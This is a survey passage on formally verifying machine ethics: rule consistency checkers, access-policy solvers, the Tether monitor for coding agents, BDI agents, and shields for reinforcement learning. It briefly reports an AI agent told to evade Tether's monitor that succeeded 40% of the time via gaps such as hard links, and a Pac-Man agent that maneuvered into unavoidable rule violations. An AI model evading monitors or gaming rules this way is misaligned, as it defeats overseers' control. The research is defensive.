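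The doctrine of double effect concerns actions that have both good and bad effects. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord automated it in 2017, and Benzmüller and colleagues cite their encoding as evidence that ethical rules need quantifiers. Under this encoding, an action passes if it is not forbidden in itself, its good effects outweigh its bad ones by a set margin, the agent intends only the good effects, and no bad effect is a means to a good one. In one version of the trolley problem, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's prover derived that diverting a runaway trolley away from a group and towards one person passes. In another, pushing a person in front of the trolley fails because the harm to that person is the means of stopping it. The derivations rely on assumptions about what causes what, how good or bad each effect is, and what the agent intends.

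Lavanya Singh's automated Kantian ethics (2022) formalizes Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same maxim, using Isabelle and a dyadic deontic logic. She represents a maxim as a circumstance, an act and a goal. On her reading, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its goal once everyone acted that way. She added this principle as an axiom and tested whether the resulting system had the properties philosophers expect of Kant's ethics. A verdict on a particular act also requires factual premises, and different premises can produce different verdicts from the same principle. For example, showing that it is wrong to make a false promise to get money requires the premise that nobody would believe such promises if everyone made false ones.

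### SLEEC rules

Rules for working machines are usually less ambitious than Gewirth's principle, but several people tend to write them, and they involve sensors and deadlines. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, describe a language for such rules. They call the rules SLEEC, after the initials of the five kinds of requirement. They developed the syntax with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who found it easier to read than the alternatives when a rule had several exceptions. One of the sample rules for a firefighting drone is:

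```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
  unless personNearby then GoHome
  unless temperature > 35
```

One rule requires the drone to sound an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, the drone must go home instead, because a loud alarm would be antisocial. If the temperature is above 35 degrees, the rule requires nothing, even with a person nearby, because heat suggests a fire and filming it matters more than a bystander's privacy. These exceptions are written as "unless" clauses, and later ones override earlier ones. Rules can also set a deadline with "within" and give a fallback for a missed deadline with "otherwise".

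Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into a process that specifies which events may happen and when. A special event marks each passing second. To compare two rules, a model checker runs their processes side by side. The rules conflict if the combined processes can reach a point where nothing more can happen, or where only time can pass.

In one example, the first rule requires the drone to go home within a minute if its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 degrees. The second forbids it to go home for five minutes after sounding an alarm. In the checker's counterexample, the battery becomes critical at 20 degrees and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the minute is up, so the first rule requires the drone to go home at once while the second still forbids it. Each rule is sensible on its own, and a reviewer who read them one by one could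 easily miss the conflict because it depends on the timing of two unrelated events.

The checker finds redundancy by testing whether one rule already excludes everything that another excludes. For example, "Sound the alarm within two seconds" makes "sound the alarm" unnecessary if both have the same trigger.

Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts, from fields including law, ethics, psychology and engineering, to write rules for the drone and for a robot that helps people dress. They added some rules of their own and ran the checks:

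| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules checked | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after revision | 9 | 16 |

The experts agreed that every reported conflict and redundancy was genuine, but many were fairly mundane. The drone could do only a few things, so the experts had often written similar rules. The dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because different experts had written the same rule using different names for the robot's abilities. These problems are worth finding, but they reflect a lack of coordination among the experts more than deep ethical disagreement.

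The checker compares rules in pairs and skips pairs that share no events. For the dressing robot, this left 49 of the 210 possible pairs to check. Checking in pairs keeps the problem manageable, but a set of rules can be inconsistent even if every pair is consistent. For example, a clinic might have to notify a patient by phone or letter, while one manager bans phone calls and another bans letters. The clinic can follow any two of these rules, but not all three.

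### Rules about access

Some of the most widely usable checkers deal with a narrower question, namely who may do what to which resource. Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services, expresses such rules as permissions and prohibitions. The clinic's two conflicting rules might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Disclose", resource)
when { context.life_in_danger &&
       resource.treating_doctor == principal };

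forbid (principal, action == Action::"Disclose", resource)
unless { resource.consent };
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a prohibition always overrides a permission. So if the treating doctor requests the record in an emergency without consent, Cedar denies the request. A checker has no inconsistency to report, because Cedar resolves the conflict in favour of the prohibition. The drafters have to check something more specific, such as whether Cedar would ever deny the treating doctor's request in an emergency.

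Cedar's developers wrote a formal definition of the language in Lean and proved general properties of it, including that prohibitions override permissions. These proofs apply to the definition, while the version that runs in practice is separate code in Rust. To check that the two agree, the developers run both on the same inputs and look for differences. Cedar can also translate rules into constraints for an SMT solver, and Lean proofs support the translation. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tether* that these analyses cover single actions rather than sequences.

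Google's *Securing the agentic era* (August 2026) announced a similar checker, built on Z3, for the Common Expression Language (CEL). Engineers use CEL to write short conditions, such as limits on which programs may run on a cluster of computers. Google presents the checker as a response to AI agents that write and rewrite rules, since an agent can produce a rule that passes every existing test and still fails on some other input.

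One of Google's examples is a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 (numbered channels for network traffic) in production systems. An agent shortens it to:

```
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

The shortened rule allows port 443 everywhere because "and" binds more tightly than "or", even though the rule looks equivalent to the original. The checker compares the two versions and returns the case where they differ, which is a system that is not in production and uses port 443. Adding parentheses fixes the rule.

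The checker can also test a rulebook against an invariant, a statement that should hold for every input. In another example, the invariant is that an unapproved request from a non-administrator never succeeds. The first rule violates this because it admits privileged programs to production without requiring approval. The checker finds the violation and returns a request that succeeds with no approval and an empty list of user groups.

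Google says that every violation the checker reports is real. If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the checker can't interpret, it returns "inconclusive". Users also set a limit on how deeply it analyses nested data, so a "verified" result may not hold beyond that depth. In its announcement, Google doesn't mention a machine-checked proof of the translation from CEL to Z3, so users have to trust that translation in a way that Cedar's users do not.

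### Rules about sequences of actions

Checks on single requests miss violations that take several steps. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an AI agent may upload a harmless status report to an outside website but must not upload a confidential inventory. If the agent copies the inventory over the report and then uploads the report, the upload command is identical to the permitted one, so a rule based only on the command cannot block this upload without also blocking the permitted one.

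Tether, their system for monitoring agents, therefore tracks state by labeling files and the agent's working memory. Every file has a confidentiality label (public, internal, sensitive or secret) and a label for whether its contents are trusted. Copying a file copies its labels, and reading a file raises the memory's confidentiality label if the file is more confidential than anything the agent has already read. Rules can refer to these labels. The upload of the overwritten report fails because the report is now labeled sensitive, no matter how many intermediate copies the agent made.

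Sistla and colleagues wrote 24 rules for coding agents and proved in Lean that the rules maintain seven invariants over sequences of any length. One invariant is that secret data never enters the agent's memory. Another is that the agent can never gain administrator privileges after it has seen sensitive or untrusted data.

The Lean proofs use induction to cover action sequences of every length. To show that the label on the agent's memory never rises to "secret", the proof assumes that the label starts no higher than "sensitive" and shows that no permitted action can then raise it to "secret". Only two of Tether's eleven kinds of action, reading a file and receiving data from the network, change this label. The rulebook blocks both when the source is secret. Otherwise, the new label is the higher of the memory's current label and the source's label, both of which are at most "sensitive".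 The label therefore stays no higher than "sensitive" after any number of actions.

The full invariant is harder to prove, because the proof must also show that secret data cannot lose its label when the agent moves it between files.

A language model writes the proofs, and Lean checks them. If the model finds no proof, it can propose a sequence of actions that breaks the invariant, which Lean can also check. Sistla and colleagues also proved general facts about the rule language, including that reordering the rules never changes a decision. They also showed that adding a rule that allows an action never overrides a rule that denies it, so someone editing a long file cannot accidentally cancel a prohibition by adding a permissive rule.

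The proofs are about abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", but an agent issues shell commands. Tether therefore runs each command in an isolated copy of the file system, watches what it does, and infers the abstract actions. Nobody has proved this inference correct. Sistla and colleagues tested it with randomly generated commands and with an AI agent that they told to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against the first version and in none against the third. One of the gaps they fixed involved hard links, which give a file a second name. The seven invariants were about the rulebook, so they could not have revealed that mistake.

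On two sets of recorded agent runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. These figures cover only runs in which Tether could trace every action. They exclude attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, such as adding malicious code to a file that the agent may edit. Some false alarms came from agents that searched an entire disk for a word. The search opened secret files, and Tether counted those files as read by the agent.

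### What a consistent rulebook leaves open

A rulebook can pass every check and still be wrong. The clinic's conflict disappears whether the drafters restore the emergency exception, delete the emergency rule or delete the consent rule. Z3 returns "unsat" in all three cases, although the unconscious patient would receive very different treatment under each rulebook. Invariants help only with dangers that someone thought to write down. Google's checker caught the unapproved program because an engineer had specified that such programs must stay out. Adedeji and colleagues acknowledge that their rules do not address whether the purpose of the research is justified. A system could satisfy all of them while an insurer used its assessments to turn people away.

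Whether a system obeys the rules is also a separate question. After revising the SLEEC rules, Getir Yaman and colleagues compared them with designs for the software that would control the two machines. Only two of the drone's rules applied to its design, and the design broke one of them. When the battery was critical, the drone would return home even if a person was nearby in dangerous heat, a situation in which the rule required an alarm.

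The dressing robot's design broke one of the five rules that applied to it. Under that rule, if the user abandoned dressing, the robot had to give them two minutes to agree to try again before calling for support. But an engineer had added a requirement that any call for support go through within one minute. The checker found a run in which the user fell and then abandoned dressing, so the robot had to complete the call within one minute but also wait two. The rulebook was consistent, and the conflict came from the engineer's requirement, which was not in it. A domain expert decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict.

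## Proving that a symbolic decision-maker chooses as its rules require

The firefighting drone and the dressing robot each had a consistent rulebook, but each one's design broke one of the rules. To prevent this, an engineer has to check the program that makes the decisions. If that program consists of explicit beliefs and rules, a model checker can examine every choice the program could make.

### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

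Much of this work uses belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. An agent's beliefs are its information about its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A programmer also gives it a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a guard (a condition that must be true before the agent can use the plan) and a list of steps. A plan for the clinic's assistant might look like this:

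```
+!answer_request : { B consent } <- send_record;
```

In a plan for sharing a patient's record, the trigger is a new goal to answer a request, the guard is the agent's belief that the patient has consented, and the only step is to send the record. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs, selects a plan whose guard is true and carries out a step. In an aircraft or a robot, the agent makes only the high-level decisions, and conventional control software carries them out.

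To verify such an agent, an engineer lists the predicates through which information reaches it, and the model checker runs the agent on every combination of their values. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that may or may not hold each of two beliefs, that there is an obstacle and that there is a path. The checker tries all four combinations and confirms that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. As Fisher (2015) told a workshop, this kind of verification covers what a system tries to do and why, but not what it actually does.

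The same check does not work on a neural network. Its input may be thousands of pixel values instead of two predicates, so a checker cannot try every combination. It also has no labeled beliefs or plans that a property could refer to. An engineer can check whether a BDI agent ever turns left while it believes a better route is available. To check this for a network, someone would first have to work out which of its internal numbers represent that belief.

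### Choosing the least bad plan

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to an agent that may have only bad options. The main example is an unmanned aircraft. Its ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, and it uses ethical reasoning only when those plans run out or fail. A route planner then proposes new plans and labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent picks the least bad plan.

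In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues described a prototype that ranks concerns by how serious it is to violate them, with a separate ranking for each phase of flight. The phase matters because moving ten metres to the left could injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but may be harmless in the air.

In Dennis's summary of the 2016 version, plan P1 is worse than plan P2 if any of these holds:

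- P1 violates a concern and P2 violates none.
- Ignoring the concerns that both plans violate, the worst violation in P1 is more serious than the worst in P2.
- Those worst violations are equally serious, but P1 violates more concerns.

This is a strict priority order, like Drechsler and Plump's. The prototype's three scenarios came from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. Higher ranks are worse:

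| Emergency | Option | Concerns at risk (rank) | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on the runway | Turn left | Own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) | Chosen |
| | Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) | |
| | Continue | Manned aircraft (4) | |
| Another aircraft approaches head-on | Turn left | Rule to turn right (2) | Chosen first |
| | Return to base | Collision with aircraft (4) | Chosen next |
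| | Emergency landing | 500-feet rule (2), objects on the ground (3), collision with aircraft (4) | |
| Fuel runs low | Land on an empty road | 500-feet rule (2), infrastructure (4) | Chosen |
| | Land in a field with power lines | Own aircraft (1), 500-feet rule (2), objects on the ground (3), infrastructure (4) | |
| | Land in a field with people | 500-feet rule (2), people (5) | |

In the head-on scenario, the aircraft has already turned right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft is still approaching. The first aircraft then turns left, and the other matches that turn too. The remaining options are to make an emergency landing or return to base. Both risk a collision, but an emergency landing also risks two other violations, so the aircraft returns to base.

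Dennis and colleagues verified four properties of the prototype in this scenario, one for each concern φ:

always (B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L))

Here L contains φ and other concerns at least as serious. The formula means that whenever the agent believes its selected plan violates φ, it also believes that every untried plan violates something in L. The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail. It explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per property.

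These four properties do not fully determine the choice. An agent that tried the emergency landing before returning to base would satisfy all of them, because both plans risk a collision. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

The 2016 checks varied the situation in three ways, according to Dennis. In one set, the plans were anonymous and could violate any combination of concerns. In another, the plans and their consequences were fixed but their availability varied, and the checker confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only if no field was available. In the last, the checker varied which plans succeeded. These checks guarantee that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

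### Who supplies the labels

The agent compares labels that someone else has attached to the plans, and the proof doesn't show that those labels are correct. In the prototype, the planners were short programs written for each scenario, and they returned routes already labelled. If the planner had left "people" off the right turn in the brake-failure scenario, that turn would have appeared to risk only the aircraft. The agent would then have steered towards an airport worker beside the runway, and the proof would still have been valid. Checking anonymous plans with every combination of labels doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that the agent compares its labels correctly.

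People also choose the ranks. The prototype's general list treats damage to property as less serious than damage to the aircraft, but the brake-failure ranking, written for one phase of flight, treats damage to the aircraft as less serious than damage to the airport's hardware. If two contexts overlapped and each ranked a concern missing from the other, the agent might have no way to compare those two concerns.

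One reply is to have the people affected approve the labels and ranks. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that eliciting values from stakeholders does not guarantee that a system is correct. Values that look reasonable can still go wrong, as in an example from Dennis's talk. A smart home assigns a value of 10 to people being safe, −1 to people leaving the house and −1 to having the lights on. It also follows the doctrine of double effect, which forbids it to intend a bad effect. The home does not evacuate people in a fire, presumably because it would have to intend their leaving, which it counts as bad, as the means of making them safe.

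Dennis therefore recommends checking the consequences of approved values as well as the code that applies them. Engineers can test whether any situation leads the system to override a basic safety requirement or break a law, and they can examine cases where they already know the right answer. These checks would expose the smart home's mistake if the engineers included a fire among the situations they checked.

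### A robot that predicts consequences

Another reply is to have the machine predict the consequences of its options instead of receiving finished labels. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot built to do this, with an ethical layer between the software that proposes tasks and the software that turns them into movements. The layer can also propose tasks itself, because a robot that only vetoes bad actions would stand by while someone walked into danger.

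The test used two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One stood in for a human, and the other had the ethical layer. The arena contained a dangerous object and a safe one. The ethical layer handled each decision as follows:

1. A simulator predicts where each proposed task would leave the robot and the human.
2. If every proposed task leaves the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human.
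3. The simulator predicts the outcomes of the added tasks.
4. A BDI agent compares all the tasks and selects one.
5. A recorder logs the predictions, the agent's beliefs and the rule it applied.

Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as the rules because they are simple and well known, and did not claim that they make a good ethical code. The agent first compares how close each task leaves the human to danger. If two tasks tie, it compares how well they carry out the human's order, and then how close they leave the robot to danger. Two tasks tie if both outcomes are good enough, for example if both keep the human beyond a set distance from the dangerous object. The agent breaks any remaining ties on practical grounds, such as how far the robot has to walk.

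An earlier version combined all the measures into a single score. That made the decisions harder to understand and verify, since arbitrary numbers can give a model checker an enormous or infinite number of states. With the newer design, the checker has to track only which task is better on each measure.

The robot's physical behaviour was tested but not formally verified. If its own objective was the dangerous object, it went to the safe one instead, but it went to the dangerous one if a human ordered it to. When the human walked towards danger, the robot intercepted the human, even if this meant disobeying an order or approaching the danger. Bremner and colleagues describe one representative trial for each of five settings and give no success rates. The simulator assumed that the human would walk in a straight line to an object and would not know which objects were dangerous. The simulator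 also mispredicted travel times, but the robot still succeeded because it replanned about once a second.

The formal proof covered the BDI agent's choices. With two tasks available, the model checker confirmed three properties:

- If the robot selects a task, the alternative would not have left the human significantly safer.
- If the alternative would have carried out the human's order better, it would have put the human in more danger.
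- If the alternative would have been safer for the robot, it would have been worse for the human or for carrying out the order.

Each check explored 1,192 states and took between 43 and 52 seconds.

In earlier work, the checked model was only weakly connected to the robot's code. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified a related system by rebuilding it in special-purpose languages on a five-by-five grid. According to Bremner and colleagues, a probabilistic analysis of that version gave results very different from the experiments. They therefore wrote the newer agent in a restricted form of Python and automatically translated it into the checker's input. Automating the translation removes a source of human error, but the proof still depends on the translation being correct, and Bremner and colleagues recommend a checker that works directly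 on Python for full assurance.

### When there are too many states

Adding a third task made the check much harder. On each of the three main measures, either task in a pair can be better or the two can be equal, so one pair has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible results. Three tasks form three pairs, with 27³ = 19,683 possible results before any tie-breakers. Bremner and colleagues stopped the check after a week. This rapid growth in the number of possibilities, known as state explosion, is the standard objection to model checking, and a realistic robot would have many more than three options.

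Bremner and colleagues also found that the robot might not select any task. The checker allowed any results for the comparisons, including impossible ones in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3, and task 3 beats task 1. No task is best in such a cycle, so the agent makes no choice. They excluded these cycles by assuming that the comparisons are consistent. The smaller model had 1,708,076 states, and each of the three properties took between 64 and 76 hours to check. The checker also confirmed that the robot eventually selects a task.

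The proof now holds only when the assumption is true. Bremner and colleagues argue informally for the assumption and note that a runtime monitor could warn when the real world violates such an assumption. They consider three tasks sufficient because the planner generates three. In the rescue trials, however, the agent compared five, because the two objects in the arena were still possible destinations.

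Verifying only the decision-making agent avoids most of the robot's complexity, but it proves nothing about the parts that supply the agent's options. If the planner never suggests a safe task, the agent can satisfy every property and still select a harmful one. Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues (2022) take modularity further in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI*, with a general framework for ethical components. Dennis illustrates the idea with separate reasoners for safety, privacy, dignity and politeness, whose advice goes to an arbiter. Engineers could check each reasoner on its own, but they would still need to show that the arbiter handles conflicts correctly.

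Theorem proving avoids listing the system's states. *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* (Mermet and Simon, 2016) represents an agent as a tree of goals and subgoals. It breaks the proof that the agent is correct into many small logical statements, which a prover can handle separately.

They represent a moral rule as a limit on the values a variable may take in a given context. For example, a car must not exceed 30 km/h on ice, and must drive at 80 km/h or more on a motorway. On an icy motorway, no speed satisfies both rules. An "ethical rule", in their terminology, says which moral rule has priority in which circumstances. The method turns the moral rules and their order into invariants that can all hold together:

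- The higher-priority rule must hold whenever it applies.
- If it does not apply, the lower-priority rule must hold.
- If both apply and some value satisfies both, the agent must choose such a value.

In their main example, agent C has to refuse a meeting that A has proposed and give A a reason. C should avoid hurting A and should tell the truth, with the first rule taking priority. The invariants allow these answers:

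| C's true reason | What C may tell A |
|---|---|
| C has a date with A's wife | C is ill, or C had an accident in B's car |
| C is ill | C is ill |
| A is bad at organizing meetings | C is ill, or C had an accident in B's car |
| C had an accident in B's car | C had an accident in B's car |

C may therefore lie only when the truth would hurt A. The rules do not distinguish between lies, so C may also make up a car accident.

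With this approach, as with any theorem prover, a failed proof does not show that the agent is at fault. Each rule can restrict only one variable, so it cannot require a lower speed for a sharper turn. Mermet and Simon derive the invariants for their examples but do not report a completed proof for a particular agent. In *Formal verification of moral values in MAS*, Bonnet, Mermet and Simon extend the approach by ordering conflicting rules according to a system of values.

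### Checking what a system ought to do

Model checkers can also work with obligations directly. Ghosh and Smith start with actions that a designer has labeled obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Their algorithm replaces each transition that involves a forbidden action with one that keeps the system in its current state. They tested it on an aircraft that must avoid obstacles before taking off. With 3 to 40 obstacles, each query took roughly 41 to 116 milliseconds.

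These times are weak evidence about state explosion, because each new obstacle only adds another stretch to the aircraft's route. Obstacles that moved independently would multiply the number of states. Most of the queries also test only whether a suitable path exists, such as one on which the aircraft eventually takes off. A positive result shows that the aircraft can take off without a forbidden action, but not that its controller will follow that path. The algorithm removes forbidden transitions before the check, so the check cannot detect a controller that would have taken one.

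Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, instead calculate obligations from how good the possible futures are. They use a logic developed by John Horty, in which time branches like a tree and each complete path has a numerical value. An action narrows the set of possible paths. An agent "sees to it that" A is true if its action guarantees A, whatever the other agents do.

One action dominates another if it leads to better results for every possible choice by the other agents. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A:

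K ⊆ |A| for every optimal action K

Here K is the set of futures that the action leaves open, and |A| is the set of futures in which A is true. As an invented example, suppose a car is behind a slower one and could overtake by using the opposite lane. The values depend on whether another driver enters that lane:

| | Opposite lane stays clear | Another driver enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 3 | 3 |
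| Overtake | 2 | 0 |

Staying behind is better in both cases, so it is the only optimal action, and the car ought to keep to its lane. If overtaking on a clear road were worth 5 instead of 2, neither action would dominate the other, so both would be optimal and the car would no longer be obliged to stay behind. This would be true even if another driver were almost certain to enter the lane, because the definition does not use probabilities.

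Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, use a similar overtaking example to show how obligations change over time. A car that wrongly enters the opposite lane must then return to its own. Their 2021 checker can also handle obligations that apply only under a condition, which their original algorithm could not.

The checker takes a proposed obligation and a model of a controller, with values attached to the model's transitions, and determines whether the controller has that obligation. It does not determine whether the controller fulfills the obligation, since an agent can violate an obligation it has. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas ran the checker on a highway-driving controller from earlier research. They suggest that designers can build obligations into a controller's objective, which they compare to adjusting the rewards of a learning system.

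They also used the logic to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed rules for how self-driving cars should avoid collisions. After formalizing some of the rules, they showed that a car could comply with them and still help cause an accident.

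## Training learned agents under formal rules

An engineer can read a BDI agent's plans and check each one. Reinforcement learning produces a decision-maker without written plans, because the agent finds out what to do by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The state then changes, partly by chance. The agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

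return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1

One common method, Q-learning, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This value is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The learned strategy, or "policy", is to take the action with the highest value. In small problems the values fit in a table, and in large ones a neural network estimates them.

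Designers can apply a formal rule either by removing the agent's forbidden actions or by leaving every action available and changing the reward to penalize breaking the rule.

### Deriving a shield

A shield is a component that lets an agent take only actions that cannot end in a violation. Bloem and others proposed shields for ordinary systems in 2015, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to agents that learn. The shield must keep the agent out of states from which a violation may be unavoidable, because blocking only the last action before a violation would often be too late. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before the edge.

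As an invented example, take a delivery robot on a floor of six cells:

| 1 | 2 (wet) | 3 (wet) |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | **5** | **6 (stairs)** |

The robot must never enter cell 6. It can move up, down, left or right, and if it drives into an outer wall it stays where it is. In the dry cells every move succeeds. In cell 2 the robot may slide into cell 3 whatever it does, and in cell 3 it may slide down the stairs whatever it does. The shield comes out of the following steps:

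1. Start with the cells that break no rule: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
2. Remove cell 3, because every action there could lead to the stairs.
3. Remove cell 2, because every action there could lead to cell 3, which is now outside the set.
4. Stop, because cells 1, 4 and 5 each have an action that is certain to keep the robot inside the set.

In symbols, let W₀ be the set of states that break no rule, and let Next(s, a) be the set of all states that could follow if the agent takes action a in state s. Each round computes

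Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some action a has Next(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ}

until a round removes nothing. Call the final set W. The shield permits action a in state s if Next(s, a) ⊆ W, and blocks it otherwise:

| Cell | Permitted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up, left, down | Right (cell 2) |
| 4 | All four | None |
| 5 | Left, down | Up (cell 2), right (stairs) |

The robot starts in W, every state in W has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads back into W. This proves that the robot never reaches the stairs, however little it has learned. No shield could guarantee this if the robot started in cell 2.

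Some rules depend on the past. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The state must then include a count of those steps as well as the robot's cell, but the construction is otherwise the same.

A shield can also enforce a duty to act, by blocking every other action. In another of their examples, a 100-litre water tank must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must hold each new setting for three seconds. The shield forces the valve open when the level is too low. It also forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank.

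### What the shield assumes

The proof assumes that the transition model is complete, so that Next(s, a) includes every state that could really follow. The model needs no probabilities. If it lists successors that never occur, the shield remains safe but blocks more actions than necessary. If it omits a successor that can occur, the shield may permit an unsafe action. For example, if cell 5 is also wet and nobody has recorded this, the shield permits a move to the left there, and the robot may slide down the stairs.

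Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their method, and argue that it is unavoidable when the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment. But the model can be much simpler than the environment. In their driving test, a car learned to drive around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, and it took two seconds to build. The computation the shield requires does not depend on the size of the neural network that picks the actions.

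In the same test, the car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the video game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and the shield enforced this without changing the score. The network played from screen images, but the shield read depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, which a real submarine could not do. Across all the tests, the shielded agents earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones, and most learned faster. Alshiekh and colleagues plot rewards but do not count the unshielded agents' violations, so it is hard to judge how many the shields prevented.

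The shield has to stay on after training. If the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the agent receives the ordinary reward, training doesn't discourage the agent from choosing the unsafe action. Penalizing the agent for each replaced action discourages unsafe choices but doesn't guarantee that the final strategy is free of them.

Later research tries to relax the requirements that the model be written in advance and that the rule stay fixed. Waga and colleagues build the model from the agent's experience during training, but this leaves the agent exposed to dangers it has not yet met. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) handles rules with parameters, so the shield can adapt when the requirement changes.

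Probabilistic logic shields, proposed by Yang, Marra, Rens and De Raedt, are for agents whose sensors are uncertain. A logic program combines the sensors' probabilities into an estimate of how likely each action is to be safe. The shield then multiplies the strategy's probability for each action by this estimate and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of a ∝ (strategy's probability of a) × P(safe | s, a)

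Suppose the strategy goes right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2, and the estimates of safety are 0.25 for right and 1 for left. Multiplying each probability by its safety estimate gives 0.2 for both directions, so the robot now goes right, the dangerous direction, half the time instead of 80% of the time. This kind of shield gives up the safety guarantee so that it can work with uncertain perception, and its estimates are only as good as the sensors' probabilities.

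### A supervisor that reasons about duties

A shield cannot help once a violation is unavoidable, and temporal logic is poorly suited to expressing exceptions and duties that follow a breach. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to filter an agent's actions. At every step, the supervisor translates the current state and the rules into logic, and the prover derives which actions are forbidden. The agent then takes whichever remaining action has the highest value under its learned strategy.

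If every action is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. For each action, it supposes that the action is obligatory and counts how many rules the prover applies and how many are defeated:

score = rules applied − rules defeated

The agent picks the option with the highest score and uses its learned strategy to break ties. Because the score only counts rules, the agent can break one grave rule to avoid breaking two trivial ones.

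The test was a "vegan" version of the arcade game *Pac-Man*. The agent moves through a maze eating food pellets while two ghosts wander at random. After eating a power pellet it can eat the ghosts for 200 points each, but the vegan rule forbids this. The supervisor applies the rule cautiously and forbids any move that might lead to eating a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 games in each setting, with one strategy that had learned to hunt ghosts and another that had learned to avoid them:

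| Strategy and rule | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting, no supervisor | 87% | 1,503.5 | 1.70 |
| Hunting, vegan rule | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 |
| Avoiding, no supervisor | 88% | 1,189.4 | 0.05 |
| Avoiding, vegan rule | 89% | 1,193.4 | 0.03 |

The rule lowered the hunting strategy's score by 19%. The drop was 292 points, less than the 340 points that 1.7 ghosts are worth, so the forbidden points account for the whole loss.

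The hunting strategy's clean record under the vegan rule did not last over more games. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) reports that Pac-Man ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games under the supervised hunting strategy. The paper proves that Pac-Man has no compliant action only when scared ghosts block every way out of its cell. The supervisor evaluates one action at a time, so it does not keep Pac-Man out of such traps.

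One remedy is to write extra rules. When researchers forbade Pac-Man from entering the cells with power pellets, it ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. When they forbade the whole regions around those cells, it could not reach all the food and won no games. The agent did badly partly because it had learned its strategy without these rules. The strategy kept ranking the forbidden move first and sometimes ranked standing still second, so the agent could stay in place until a ghost caught it. They conclude that agents may need to learn the task and the rules together.

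The rules' representation of the game also left a loophole, the same kind of failure as the unrecorded wet floor. In a variant that protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man and that ghost could enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so no rule applied, but the game then counted the ghost as eaten.

The supervisor does better with rules that a shield's usual language handles badly. One experiment added a contrary-to-duty obligation: if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. This lets the supervisor rank violations. Another experiment lifted the ban on eating ghosts for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had eaten one. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man broke the rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the points from permitted ghosts had taught the agent to get into positions where the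 first violation was unavoidable. They suggest withholding rewards that result from a violation.

### Changing what the agent is rewarded for

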